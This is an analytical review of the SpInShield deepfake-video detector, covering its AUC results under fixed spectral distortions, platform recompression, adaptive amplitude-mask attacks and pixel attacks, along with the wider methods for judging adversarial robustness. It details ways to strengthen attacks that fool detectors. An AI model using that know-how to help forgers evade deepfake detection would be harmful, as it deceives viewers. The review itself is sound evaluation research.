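Celeb-DF, DeepFakeDetection, DeeperForensics and WildDeepfake, four of the six test collections, are established. Gu and colleagues made the other two by applying the generators DiffSwap and DaGAN to faces from FFHQ. They don't explain how they obtained genuine 16-frame clips from FFHQ, which consists of still photographs, so the results on these two collections are harder to interpret.

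On clean videos, SpInShield's average AUC was 93.3%, slightly above DFD-FCG's 91.7%. *Towards More General Video-based Deepfake Detection through Facial Component Guided Adaptation* (2024) introduced DFD-FCG, which adds spatial and temporal modules to the CLIP image encoder and trains the spatial module to focus on key parts of the face. The two detectors also had similar scores on two further collections. SpInShield scored 91.0% against DFD-FCG's 90.7% on talking faces from three generators, and 91.4% against 91.6% on FFIW, a collection of forgeries from uncontrolled settings. SLF, which tracks how a face's internal style code changes over time, averaged 86.0% on the main six collections.

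The fixed suite has four distortions. All of them change amplitudes and keep phases, and their settings are random draws that take no account of the detector:

- **Random band masking** suppresses one to three bands, each covering one to four of the transform's frequencies. A 16-frame clip has only eight frequencies above DC, so this can remove most of the motion spectrum.
- **The narrow-band notch** weakens a region one or two frequencies wide.
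- **Spectral tilt** changes the log-amplitude at frequency ω by β₁ω + β₂ω², where ω runs from 0 to 0.5 cycles per frame and each β is a random number between −1.5 and 1.5. At the fastest flicker, this can triple an amplitude or cut it to a third.
- **Log-amplitude noise** adds an independent random number to the log-amplitude at each frequency.

| Distortion | SpInShield | SLF, the best rival | Lead |
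|---|---|---|---|
| Band masking | 89.35% | 69.07% | 20.28 |
| Notch | 90.47% | 71.37% | 19.10 |
| Tilt | 88.47% | 66.64% | 21.83 |
| Noise | 87.43% | 63.46% | 23.97 |
| Average | 88.94% | 67.64% | 21.30 |

The average lead of 21.30 points appears in the paper's abstract. The rivals' losses are striking because the distortions are slight. Gu and colleagues report peak signal-to-noise ratios of 46 to 56 decibels, or a typical change of 0.4 to 1.2 brightness levels out of 255.

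However, SpInShield trained on masks that change amplitude and keep phase, while the rivals trained without them. Gu and colleagues kept the four fixed distortions out of SpInShield's training, so the suite tests whether training on one kind of amplitude change helps with others, and the results clearly show that it does. But they are weaker evidence about attacks of a different kind, and they don't show that SpInShield's architecture is better than SLF's.

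Gu and colleagues retrained four comparison detectors on training videos smoothed over time, but this didn't close the gap with SpInShield. The detectors' average AUCs under the four distortions rose by 1.4 to 3.7 points, while SpInShield's rose by 0.3. However, smoothing is a weak substitute for varied amplitude masks, and nobody has reported retraining SLF or DFD-FCG with such masks.

### Which parts of the training matter

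Gu and colleagues trained several variants on the VideoMAE backbone and tested them on the fixed suite.

| Training | Average AUC, fixed suite |
|---|---|
| Plain VideoMAE | 57.83% |
| With random amplitude noise | 63.22% |
| Fixed random masks, both invariance terms | 78.37% |
| Learned masks, no verdict term | 79.89% |
| Learned masks, no feature term | 81.50% |
| Full SpInShield | 88.94% |

The third row is the most informative comparison because it differs from full SpInShield only in the source of the masks. Gu and colleagues ran the finished generator on validation videos, recorded the mean and spread of its log-gains at each frequency, and drew random masks from those statistics. On average, the random masks were 97% as strong as the learned ones. The learned masks gave an AUC 10.57 points higher, so the gain doesn't come from strength alone.

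Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the generator adapting as the detector improves. That may be right, but the generator also sets gains to suit each patch of each video, while the random masks do not depend on the video. Training the detector against a frozen copy of the finished generator would separate the two effects, because the masks would still suit each video but would no longer adapt to the detector.

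Even with random masks, the detector scored 10.7 points higher than SLF. Ordinary augmentation combined with the two invariance terms therefore gives about half of SpInShield's lead on the fixed suite without a learned adversary.

SpInShield's training also improved performance on clean videos. A plain VideoMAE V2 with the same starting weights and training settings averaged 78.1% on clean videos from the six collections, while SpInShield averaged 93.3%. The backbone's earlier training on general video therefore can't account for SpInShield's result on clean videos.

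The choice of settings may slightly inflate the fixed-suite score. Gu and colleagues varied the mask strength α and found that AUC peaked at 88.94% when α was 0.6. Weaker masks left the dependence on amplitude in place, and stronger ones destroyed useful evidence. The team chose the weights of the invariance terms from a similar comparison. The peak is also the average reported as the main result, so the test videos and distortions seem to have influenced the settings. This is very unlikely to explain a 21-point lead, but it makes small differences between variants less reliable.

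### Recompressed and re-shared videos

The next tests alter the video file before the program finds and crops the face. They include operations that change phases as well as amplitudes, and SpInShield didn't train on any of them.

| Processing | SpInShield | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to YouTube or TikTok, then download | 89.92% | SLF, 83.11% | 6.81 |
| Resizing, denoising, frame-rate conversion, repeated compression | 87.53% | PTFD, 78.72% | 8.81 |
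| The same chain with heavy compression and a drop to 10 frames per second | 83.28% | DFD-FCG, 75.38% | 7.90 |
| YouTube, then WhatsApp-style sharing | 84.44% | SLF, 76.31% | 8.13 |

SpInShield leads in every row, but by 7 to 9 points instead of 21. Some of that lead existed before any processing, since SpInShield was 7.3 points ahead of SLF on clean videos. SpInShield lost 3.4 points when the videos passed through YouTube or TikTok, while SLF lost 2.9. SpInShield's training shows more benefit under harsher processing. Under the heaviest compression, it lost 10.0 points, compared with 13.1 for SLF and 16.3 for DFD-FCG.

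Gu and colleagues describe changes to the temporal spectrum as common in practice, because filtering, denoising and re-encoding all cause them. The results only partly support using the fixed suite to represent such processing. SLF lost about 18 points to the suite's barely visible amplitude changes but fewer than three to a platform's compression, so for SLF at least, the suite's distortion is much more damaging than that of ordinary sharing. DFD-FCG, however, lost 15.6 points to the same platform's compression.

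### The adaptive test

Gu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack separately against every detector.

| Collection | SpInShield | DFD-FCG | SLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 67.74% | 60.43% | 55.74% |
| DeepFakeDetection | 66.42% | 65.78% | 60.18% |
| DeeperForensics | 72.86% | 64.92% | 62.45% |
| WildDeepfake | 61.83% | 53.47% | 49.61% |
| DiffSwap | 63.27% | 55.86% | 51.36% |
| DaGAN | 63.91% | 56.21% | 56.27% |
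| Average | 66.01% | 59.45% | 55.94% |

An AUC of 66.01% means that the detector gives a fake a higher score than a genuine video in about two out of three pairs, compared with more than nine out of ten on clean videos. SpInShield still had the highest AUC on all six collections, although it was only 0.64 points ahead of DFD-FCG on DeepFakeDetection. The other competing detectors averaged between 48.87% and 56.12%, and plain VideoMAE averaged 46.73%.

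The averages from all the tests show how much SpInShield's apparent advantage depends on the choice of test. The processing column is the mean of the four rows in the earlier table.

| Detector | Clean | Processing | Fixed suite | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpInShield | 93.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 66.01% |
| DFD-FCG | 91.7% | 75.6% | 65.5% | 59.45% |
| SLF | 86.0% | 77.7% | 67.6% | 55.94% |
| Lead over the best rival | 1.6 | 8.6 | 21.3 | 6.56 |

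SpInShield's lead over its best rival is less than a third as large under the adaptive attack as on the fixed suite. The best rival also changes, from SLF on the fixed suite to DFD-FCG under the adaptive attack. DFD-FCG ranks only fifth among the nine published rivals on the fixed suite, so a reader who used that suite to choose the strongest alternative to SpInShield would not have chosen it.

SpInShield's advantage is real, but the fixed suite overstated it, and its size under the adaptive attack depends on the measure. Compared with clean videos, the fixed suite lowered AUC by about 4 points for SpInShield, 18 for SLF and 26 for DFD-FCG. The adaptive attack lowered it by about 27, 30 and 32 points respectively, so the losses were much closer together. But a detector with a higher clean AUC has more points it can lose. If one counts only the part of each AUC above 50%, SpInShield kept 37%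 of its clean margin under the adaptive attack, DFD-FCG 23% and SLF 16%. By that measure SpInShield is still clearly more robust, though it had kept 90% of its margin on the fixed suite.

The adaptive attacker is also limited to smaller changes than some of the fixed distortions make. It can change each log-amplitude by at most 0.5, while the tilt can change one by up to 1.125 and a notch can remove a frequency almost completely. The attack still lowered every detector's average more than any fixed distortion did. SpInShield averaged 87.43% under random noise, its worst fixed distortion, and 66.01% under the attack.

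The attack lowered DFD-FCG's AUC only slightly more than random noise did, to 59.45% compared with 60.62%. On the DiffSwap and DaGAN collections, noise did more damage than the optimised mask, lowering the AUC to 52.48% and 51.65%, compared with 55.86% and 56.21% under the attack. This happened with no other detector on any collection. Gu and colleagues don't state the spread of the noise, so the noise may have exceeded the attacker's limit. The search may also have worked poorly against DFD-FCG. In that case, DFD-FCG's true AUC under attack would be lower and SpInShield's lead would be larger than 6.56 points, unless a better search also found more damaging masks for SpInShield.

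Gu and colleagues report adaptive results for only one of the training variants, plain VideoMAE. The ablations therefore show which parts of the training help on the fixed suite, but not which parts help against an adaptive attack. The learned generator might help more against such an attack, because random masks rarely resemble the worst case. Or its 10-point benefit might shrink, as the lead over the rivals did. Running the same attack on the detector trained with random masks would settle this.

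### Removing amplitude altogether

Gu and colleagues also tested the detectors on videos with all amplitude information removed, leaving only phase. SpInShield's average AUC fell 13.7 points, from 93.3% to 79.6%. The nine other detectors lost between 24.9 and 29.6 points and ended between 52.1% and 64.5%. PTFD, the amplitude-based detector by Kim and colleagues, lost the most, but only slightly more than the other eight, perhaps because it can also rely on its colour-frame branch.

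Gu and colleagues conclude that SpInShield uses phase more effectively than the other detectors. The result is consistent with this, but phase-only videos are also very unusual. Giving every frequency the same amplitude, for example, makes faint sensor noise on a still forehead as strong as the movement of the lips. SpInShield was trained on thousands of clips with altered amplitudes and the other detectors weren't, so some of the gap may come from this training on distorted videos.

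SpInShield scored 79.6% with no amplitude information and 66.01% with amplitudes that an attacker had adjusted. It did worse on the adjusted videos even though they keep far more of the original information, since the attacker changes each amplitude by at most 65%. This is probably because the detector can still use its other evidence when amplitudes are missing, while adjusted amplitudes can push its score the wrong way. The other detectors show the same pattern, but their gaps are at most 7.3 points, compared with 13.6 for SpInShield.

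The adaptive result also counts against the strongest claim that Gu and colleagues make for the training. They plotted SpInShield's features for clean and masked clips in two dimensions, saw that the two groups overlapped, and described the encoder as "amplitude-blind". If the encoder ignored amplitude, an attacker who changes only amplitude would have no gradient to follow, apart from small side effects of clipping. The groups can overlap in a plot even when the features of individual videos move enough to change the videos' ranking. The verdict term was meant to prevent such changes in ranking, but did so only in part under the adaptive attack.

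### Forgeries outside the test

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the drop under the adaptive attack is still a substantial weakness. They also note that SpInShield ignores sound, so it can't check whether speech matches the lips. They tested mainly face swaps and face reenactment, in which a program transfers one person's expressions to another's face. They didn't test videos generated entirely from a text prompt, and they leave open whether detectors of such videos depend on temporal amplitudes in the same way.

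There is some reason to expect a difference. Liu and colleagues studied full-body videos in which a diffusion model animates a still portrait to follow someone else's movements. They traced the direction of gaze in 30 genuine videos, 30 fakes from FaceForensics++ and 30 animated portraits. Gaze jittered from frame to frame in the FaceForensics++ fakes, fluctuated moderately in the genuine videos and was unusually smooth in the animated portraits. A detector that had learned to treat jitter as a sign of forgery might therefore rate the animated portraits as more genuine than real videos. Liu and colleagues found spatial traces most useful, around the outline of the body and in areas of background that the movement uncovers. A temporal mask could still alter the moving edges, but the balance of spatial and temporal evidence is clearly different from that in a face swap.

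Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, applied similar training to fully generated video. Their method, FORGE, also trains the detector on clean and perturbed versions of each video and penalises disagreement between the two with the same symmetric formula as SpInShield. But it perturbs the network's internal features instead of temporal amplitudes, and it targets features that reveal which generator made the video. On 29 test sets outside its training data, FORGE averaged 92.62 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, which was 5.31 points above the best of eight other detectors. The paper also reports that FORGE withstood four common kinds of post-processing. These distortions are fixed, so, as with SpInShield's fixed suite, it remains uncertain how well the detector would withstand an attacker who searches for effective perturbations.

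Zhou and colleagues measured how much unwanted information about the generator remained in the features. They froze the detector and trained a simple classifier on its features to identify which of ten generators had made a video, using five examples from each. The classifier's accuracy was 73.9% with the ordinary detector and 43.4% after FORGE training, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. An equivalent test on SpInShield would train a new classifier to recognise masked clips from the frozen features. This would measure the remaining dependence on amplitude more directly than a two-dimensional plot does.

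## How to tell whether the attack was strong enough

An AUC measured under attack is only an upper limit on a detector's robustness, because a better search might lower it further. On the videos that Gu and colleagues tested, SpInShield's AUC under the worst permitted masks is at most 66.01%, and it could be far lower. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but a successful one proves that the detector can be fooled, because anyone can run the detector on the altered video and check the score.

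Random testing doesn't solve this problem, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A lower limit requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change can succeed. Such proofs exist for some networks designed to make them possible, including one classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers reported an accuracy of 96.38% under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 93.96% under a stronger attack, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The true figure is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, at least 2.4 points below what the designers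 reported. Nobody has such a proof for SpInShield, and Carlini and colleagues note that proofs are often out of reach even for networks of modest size.

Comparisons between detectors are uncertain too. SpInShield's lead of 6.56 points over DFD-FCG is the difference between two upper limits, so a better attack could widen, shrink or reverse it.

### Why 50% is not the floor

Gu and colleagues describe the undefended detectors in their adaptive test as dropping close to chance level, which is an AUC of about 50%. An attacker can push the AUC well below that, as in the earlier example with four fakes. A random distortion tends to leave the AUC near 50% because it erases the differences between fakes and genuine videos, but an attacker who follows the gradient can keep lowering it.

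Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, mainly attacked a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained on images from one GAN. The detector also recognised fakes from ten other generators and withstood blurring and JPEG compression. In the attacks listed here, Carlini and Farid altered only the fakes.

| Change to the fakes | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
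|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of up to 40% of pixels | Full | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| Lowest bit of any pixel | Full | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch, the same for every image, covering 1% of the area | Full | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| One altered input to the generator StyleGAN, the same for every image | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Changes made against a substitute detector | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An AUC of 0.0005 means that a fake scored higher than a genuine image in about one of every 2,000 pairs. For the attack with no access to the detector, Carlini and Farid trained their own substitute, a smaller network with a clean AUC of only 0.85. The changes that fooled the substitute still reduced the better detector's AUC to well below 0.5.

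Error rates can cause the same confusion about chance. At a threshold that flags 5% of genuine images, random guessing would also catch 5% of the fakes. Carlini and Farid describe a detector that catches 50% at that threshold as performing at chance, but this is much better than guessing. Their stronger attack cut the figure to 0.1%, far below the 5% expected from guessing.

Newer image detectors resist attack no better than the ones in these 2020 results. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven of them directly, changing each pixel by at most 16/255 in both real and fake images. The AUC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. If an undefended detector stays near 50% under a white-box attack, the attack was probably too weak.

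### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Almost no published defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these tests were any good, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the defences had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen, and in most cases the defended network ended up no more accurate under attack than an undefended one.

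They needed no new techniques. A common fault in the original tests of the thirteen defences was that the designers reused an attack known for breaking an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

It helps to keep the attack simple, because if it fails, it is easier to find out why. Tramèr and colleagues started with ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss and added complications only when that failed. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced.

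Another check is whether the attack uses a consistent loss, as in the earlier example of a mask shared by two clips. With an inconsistent loss, the input with the highest loss may be one that the model still classifies correctly, so even a perfect search can fail, and more steps and restarts won't fix that.

They also recommend trying several search methods. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest few values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless as a guide. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested the same defence with four methods. One gradient-based method left the accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, and two others reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%. A random search that used only the model's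 scores reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four methods reduced it to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

Finally, the robustness of a model trained on adversarial examples depends on the attack that produced them. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding certain defences to adversarial training, in several cases, made the model less robust than the training alone, because the attack used in training often missed adversarial examples that existed. SpInShield could have this problem, since a small network produces its training masks in a single pass. However, Gu and colleagues tested it with a separate search for each video, so they avoided testing the defence only with the attack it trained on, a mistake Carlini and colleagues warn against.

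### AutoAttack and the problem with cross-entropy

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, instead provides an automated minimum standard. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, a separate method that looks for the smallest change that flips the verdict, and the score-only random search mentioned above. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds.

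AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the designers' reported figures under attack for 48 of 49 deterministic models taken from recent papers. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the designers' result, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Croce and Hein identify the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why ordinary PGD fails. SpInShield's attacker uses both. For a detector with two classes, let m be the margin, the raw score of the correct class minus that of the other, and p the probability that the detector gives the correct class. Then

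$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial m}=-(1-p)$$

The gradient with respect to the input carries the same factor, which is 0.05 for a fake that the detector gives a 95% probability of being fake, and 0.0001 at 99.99%. If the detector is extremely confident, the computer may round the gradient to zero, and the search stops even though the detector may be easy to fool. One model in Croce and Hein's tests was 81.30% accurate on clean images and 79.67% accurate under their improved PGD with cross-entropy. The same method with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16%. When they divided the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, the attack with cross-entropy also became much more effective.

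If PGD takes steps of a fixed length, a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless it rounds to zero. Gu and colleagues don't specify whether their step of 0.05 is a fixed length or is multiplied by the gradient. If it is multiplied by the gradient, the attack would hardly change the masks of the fakes that SpInShield detects most confidently, because their gradients are small.

Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. A real-or-fake detector has no third class, so AutoAttack needs changes before it can test such a detector. The simplest substitute is to attack the raw score, as Carlini and Farid did. This suits AUC because the raw score and the probability give the same ranking for a single clip.

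The improved PGD starts with steps of twice the limit. Whenever progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. Step size also affects attacks on detectors. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked image detectors through substitute models with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), steps of 0.01 lowered the AUC by 64.8% of its clean value, while steps of 0.05 lowered it by only 40.1%. A tester who tried only the larger step would have judged the detectors much more robust than they were.

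AutoAttack became a standard first test for image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack. The second figure is needed because an attack designed for one model sometimes lowers its accuracy more than AutoAttack does.

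### Checks that expose a weak attack

Some relationships between attacks must hold if the tester has run them properly. An attacker with more freedom or more information can always ignore the extra, so should never do worse. Carlini and colleagues turned this into a set of checks:

- Many small steps should do more damage than one large step, and doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.
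- A larger budget should always do more damage, and an unlimited one should succeed every time.
- The search should start from several random points. They suggest at least ten.
- A search should do more damage than random changes of the same size.
- White-box attacks should beat gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from another model, on almost every individual item as well as on average.
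- The same attack should defeat a similar model without the defence.

Passing every check doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could satisfy the whole list, and that some of the best defences fail parts of it. Failing a check is more informative, because it usually means that a better attack exists.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026) compares two attacks on autoencoder-based detectors at limits from 1/255 to 10/255. One maximises the difference between the image and its reconstruction, which is close to what the detectors measure. The other maximises the change in the autoencoder's internal code for the image. For one detector, the first attack kept lowering the AUC as the limit rose, while under the second the AUC levelled off at about 0.4 after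 4/255 and then rose slightly. Using only the second attack at a single limit would have made the detector look more robust than it was, but testing a range of limits showed that this attack had stopped improving.

Eddoubi and colleagues report the other example without commenting on it. When they doubled the pixel limit from 16/255 to 32/255, the AUC of one CLIP-based detector under direct attack rose from 0.05 to 0.07. Images made against a different CLIP-based detector lowered it to 0.01. The direct attack therefore failed two checks, because it did less damage with a larger budget and less damage than a transferred attack. They had chosen ten steps because longer searches tend to transfer less well, and ten may have been too few for a direct attack. The weak attack hardly matters here, because an AUC of 0.07 is still a complete failure for the detector, but with a more robust detector,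 the same fault in the attack could be mistaken for robustness.

Both studies also describe such testing as uncommon. Most new image detectors are still tested against compression and blur but not against an optimised attack. Gu and colleagues' adaptive test therefore goes further than the testing most detectors receive, although it omits several of these checks.

### Checking the SpInShield test

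Gu and colleagues attacked each detector separately and state that the attack loss converged every time. They do not report the number of steps, the penalty weights, results at any other limit, or any gradient-free or transferred masks. They also do not say whether the attacker altered genuine videos as well as fakes.

Convergence is limited evidence that the attack was strong enough, because a search that has stopped improving may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step tended to level off early, and at a lower loss than their improved version reached, whichever step size they chose. Ten restarts help with this, but they all use the same loss and step size. If that loss included the penalties, it could also converge while more damaging masks remained within the limit.

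The undefended detectors give the clearest reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough. The search left the nine published rivals and plain VideoMAE with AUCs between 46.73% and 59.45%. Under the fixed suite's random amplitude noise, the same ten detectors averaged between 54.60% and 63.46%. The search lowered their AUCs by only 1.2 to 8.3 points more than the noise did, compared with 21.4 points more for SpInShield. But in Eddoubi and colleagues' tests of image detectors, optimised changes did several times as much damage as random noise within the same limit. The noise in Gu and colleagues' suite may have exceeded the attacker's ±0.5 limit, so the results don't clearly fail the random-change check. Still, they look more like the attack erased evidence than reversed the detectors' ranking of real and fake videos.

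Gu and colleagues' pixel attack helps narrow down the cause. They ran the same 20-step PGD against both DFD-FCG and SpInShield, and neither detector had trained on such attacks.

| Limit per pixel | SpInShield | DFD-FCG | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% | 91.7% | 1.6 |
| 2/255 | 79.2% | 67.3% | 11.9 |
| 4/255 | 65.0% | 57.1% | 7.9 |

SpInShield's lead at both limits is evidence that its training helps against more than amplitude changes. The results also pass the budget check, as far as two limits can show. But DFD-FCG's AUC fell by 24.4 points over the first 2/255 and by only 10.2 over the next 2/255, as it approached 50%. The attack may have succeeded on the easiest fakes first, or 20 steps may have been too few to make full use of the larger limit. The second explanation is hard to judge because Gu and colleagues don't give the step size for this test.

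A score of 57.1% is surprisingly high for an undefended detector, because similar or smaller changes have brought other detectors to zero or close to it. Carlini and Farid took an image detector almost to zero with changes of only 1/255. Musso and colleagues took a detector with a CLIP backbone to 0.00 at 8/255, and DFD-FCG is also built on CLIP. Video detectors may be harder to fool, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

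The pixel attack had about 2.4 million free values per clip and, as far as Gu and colleagues describe it, no smoothness penalty. They also attacked the clips themselves, so averaging ten clips should have been no obstacle. Too few gains, penalties and clip averaging therefore can't explain why the pixel attack stopped above 50%. The remaining explanations are a small limit, a weak search or attacks on only one class of video, and any of these could have affected the mask attack too. A weak search seems the most likely, although the mask attack may also have had its own obstacles.

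Gu and colleagues could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few free gains | Compare 8 gains per clip, 512, and separate gains for every pixel | AUC keeps falling as gains are added |
| Limit too small | Repeat the attack at ±0.25, ±1 and ±2 | AUC falls steadily and passes 50% |
| Penalties | Set both weights to zero | AUC falls with the limit still at ±0.5 |
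| Clip averaging | Give each clip its own mask, or score single clips | AUC is much lower than with a shared mask |
| Only one class attacked | Attack the fakes, the genuine videos, then both | AUC is much lower when both are attacked |
| Weak search | Double the steps, attack the raw score, try gradient-free and transferred masks | Any of these lowers AUC under the same limits |

Whether an attack alters only fakes or genuine videos too could matter a great deal. Suppose the scores of fakes and genuine videos follow bell curves of equal width. If an attack lowers the AUC from 93.3% to 66.01% by moving only the fakes, it would lower it to about 25% by also moving the genuine videos equally far in the opposite direction. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Carlini and Farid found genuine images harder to flip. They had to change almost 7% of the pixels to make half of the genuine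 images look fake, but only 1% to make half of the fakes look genuine. The formula for SpInShield's attacker applies to either class. If Gu and colleagues attacked both, the choice of class can't explain their result, and a weak search becomes a more likely explanation.

Raising the limits on a mask may not defeat the detector, even though an unlimited pixel attack must succeed because it can turn every image the same grey. A mask can't change the DC term, so cutting every other frequency to almost nothing leaves a still picture of the clip's average. A detector that finds evidence of forgery in that picture will keep flagging it. Very large boosts could ruin the picture through clipping, but that would hardly be an amplitude attack any more. If SpInShield's AUC levelled off under huge cuts, it could be relying on static evidence, which would be a real strength against masks.

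The search should be tested first, since a weak one would distort all the other experiments. For example, extra gains would look useless if the attacker couldn't find good values for them. One basic check is to run the attack code on a detector whose best mask is known. For the toy detector described earlier, with the penalties off, the code should return −0.5 for the slow oscillation and 0.5 for the flicker. Any other result would indicate a fault.

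A stronger check on SpInShield needs no gradients. If the whole face shares eight gains and each is either −0.5 or 0.5, there are only 256 possible masks. A tester can try all of them on every clip, which takes about as many detector runs as ten restarts of 25 steps. All 256 masks are also permitted when each patch has its own gains. With the penalties off, if one of them fools the detector more than the optimised mask does, the optimisation missed a better attack.

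Testing transferred masks would take even less effort. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a version of the model without the defence, then trying the resulting inputs on the defended one. Plain VideoMAE is the obvious undefended model to use here, and Gu and colleagues have already attacked it. Some of SpInShield's robustness might come from training that made its gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness. If so, masks made against plain VideoMAE could fool SpInShield on videos where the direct attack failed.

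## The perturbation budget and whether the attack survives in a real file

SpInShield's 66.01% applies to an attacker who can change each log-amplitude by at most 0.5 and who seems to give the detector a grid of numbers instead of a video file. A forger working with real videos might be willing to make larger changes than this limit allows. But skipping the file may let the tested attacker use changes too fine to survive being saved as a video.

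### What a limit of 0.5 allows

A limit of 0.5 on Δ allows gains from 0.607 to 1.649, or about 4.3 decibels either way (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the gain). Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the attacker can reduce the energy at any frequency to 37% of its original value or raise it to 272%.

| Source of the change | Largest change in log-amplitude | Gains | Decibels |
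|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacker | 0.5 | 0.607 to 1.649 | ±4.3 |
| SpInShield's training masks | 0.6 | 0.549 to 1.822 | ±5.2 |
| Spectral tilt, slowest oscillation | 0.10 | 0.905 to 1.105 | ±0.9 |
| Spectral tilt, fastest flicker | 1.125 | 0.325 to 3.080 | ±9.8 |
| Notch | no limit | 0 to 1 | no lower limit |

Gu and colleagues don't explain why they chose a limit of 0.5. SpInShield's training covered both this limit and this type of mask, while its rivals' training did not, which probably accounts for part of its lead in the adaptive test. It is hard to judge how large a part, because Gu and colleagues don't report how often the training masks came near ±0.5.

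A test inside the training range is still a reasonable way to check whether the training worked. SpInShield lost 27 points of AUC to a kind of change it was trained on, so unfamiliarity can't explain the loss.

In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested a defence against larger perturbations than it was trained to resist. They replaced the CLIP model in an image detector with versions that other researchers had trained to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255 or 4/255. They then altered the test images by up to 8/255, using perturbations optimised against other detectors.

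| Backbone | Clean AUC | AUC under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.4% | 0.1% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 88.3% | 60.5% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Robustness extended beyond the training limit, but it was weaker against attacks at four times that limit than at twice the limit. A direct attack on the defended detectors might have lowered robustness in both cases. SpInShield might weaken similarly against masks beyond ±0.6, which Gu and colleagues didn't test.

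In tests with changes from outside the mask family, SpInShield outperformed its rivals on recompressed videos and outperformed DFD-FCG under pixel-space PGD. These results suggest that it did not merely memorise its training masks. But recompression does not search for the detector's weaknesses, and the PGD comparison included only one rival. An optimised attack on the timing of movement, which would alter phase as well as amplitude, remains untested.

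### A smaller change that does more harm

The tilt, the notch and the adaptive mask can't be ranked by size of distortion, because each test includes changes that the others can't make. The notch and the tilt can both exceed the attacker's limit, but the tilt does so only at high frequencies. At the four slowest frequencies in a 16-frame clip, up to 6.25 cycles per second, the tilt can change log-amplitude by at most 0.10, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.47, while the attacker can change it by 0.5 at each. Most facial movement is slow, so it falls in the range where the attacker can make larger changes than the tilt.

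The two sets of changes also overlap. The range of the tilt's random settings implies that about 65% of tilts stay within ±0.5 at every frequency. The attacker could have used any of these, and its search found masks that lowered SpInShield's average AUC by another 22 points.

In still images, Mavali and colleagues found an even larger effect of searching. When they ran ordinary PGD against one detector and tested the resulting images on another, the average AUC was 48.8%. When they optimised against three detectors together and tested on a fourth, the average fell to 0.1%. Both attacks had a pixel limit of 8/255 and damaged the images about equally, with peak signal-to-noise ratios of 34.0 and 34.1 decibels. They conclude that the optimisation technique matters more than the size of the budget.

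Because neither the fixed set nor the adaptive set contains the other, an attacker who could choose from both would do at least as much harm as one restricted to either. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the effect. On two of the six collections, random amplitude noise hurt DFD-FCG more than the optimised mask did. Taking the lower figure for each collection reduces DFD-FCG's average from 59.45% to 58.1%, while SpInShield's stays at 66.01%, so SpInShield's lead grows from 6.56 points to 7.9. Choosing the worst change for each video could lower both averages further.

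### What viewers would notice

A limit on log-amplitude is relative, so it allows large changes in brightness where the face moves and tiny ones where it is still. Suppose a pixel on the forehead varies by one brightness level around its average and a pixel at the edge of the lips varies by 40. If every frequency takes the maximum gain of 1.649, the forehead pixel changes by at most 0.65 levels and the lip pixel by 26. A pixel attack with a limit of 4/255 could change each pixel by at most four levels.

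The altered clip can also look odd. At a uniform gain of 1.649, each new frame is 165% of the original frame minus 65% of the clip's average, so a moving mouth would leave a faint negative image of itself. If neighbouring patches have different gains, movement could look discontinuous at the border between them.

Before clipping, any permitted mask can change a clip's pixels by a root-mean-square total of at most 65% of the change needed to freeze the clip at its average frame. A tester can calculate this limit for any video without running an attack. The limit doesn't show whether a viewer would notice the change, because a small total can include a large change in one place.

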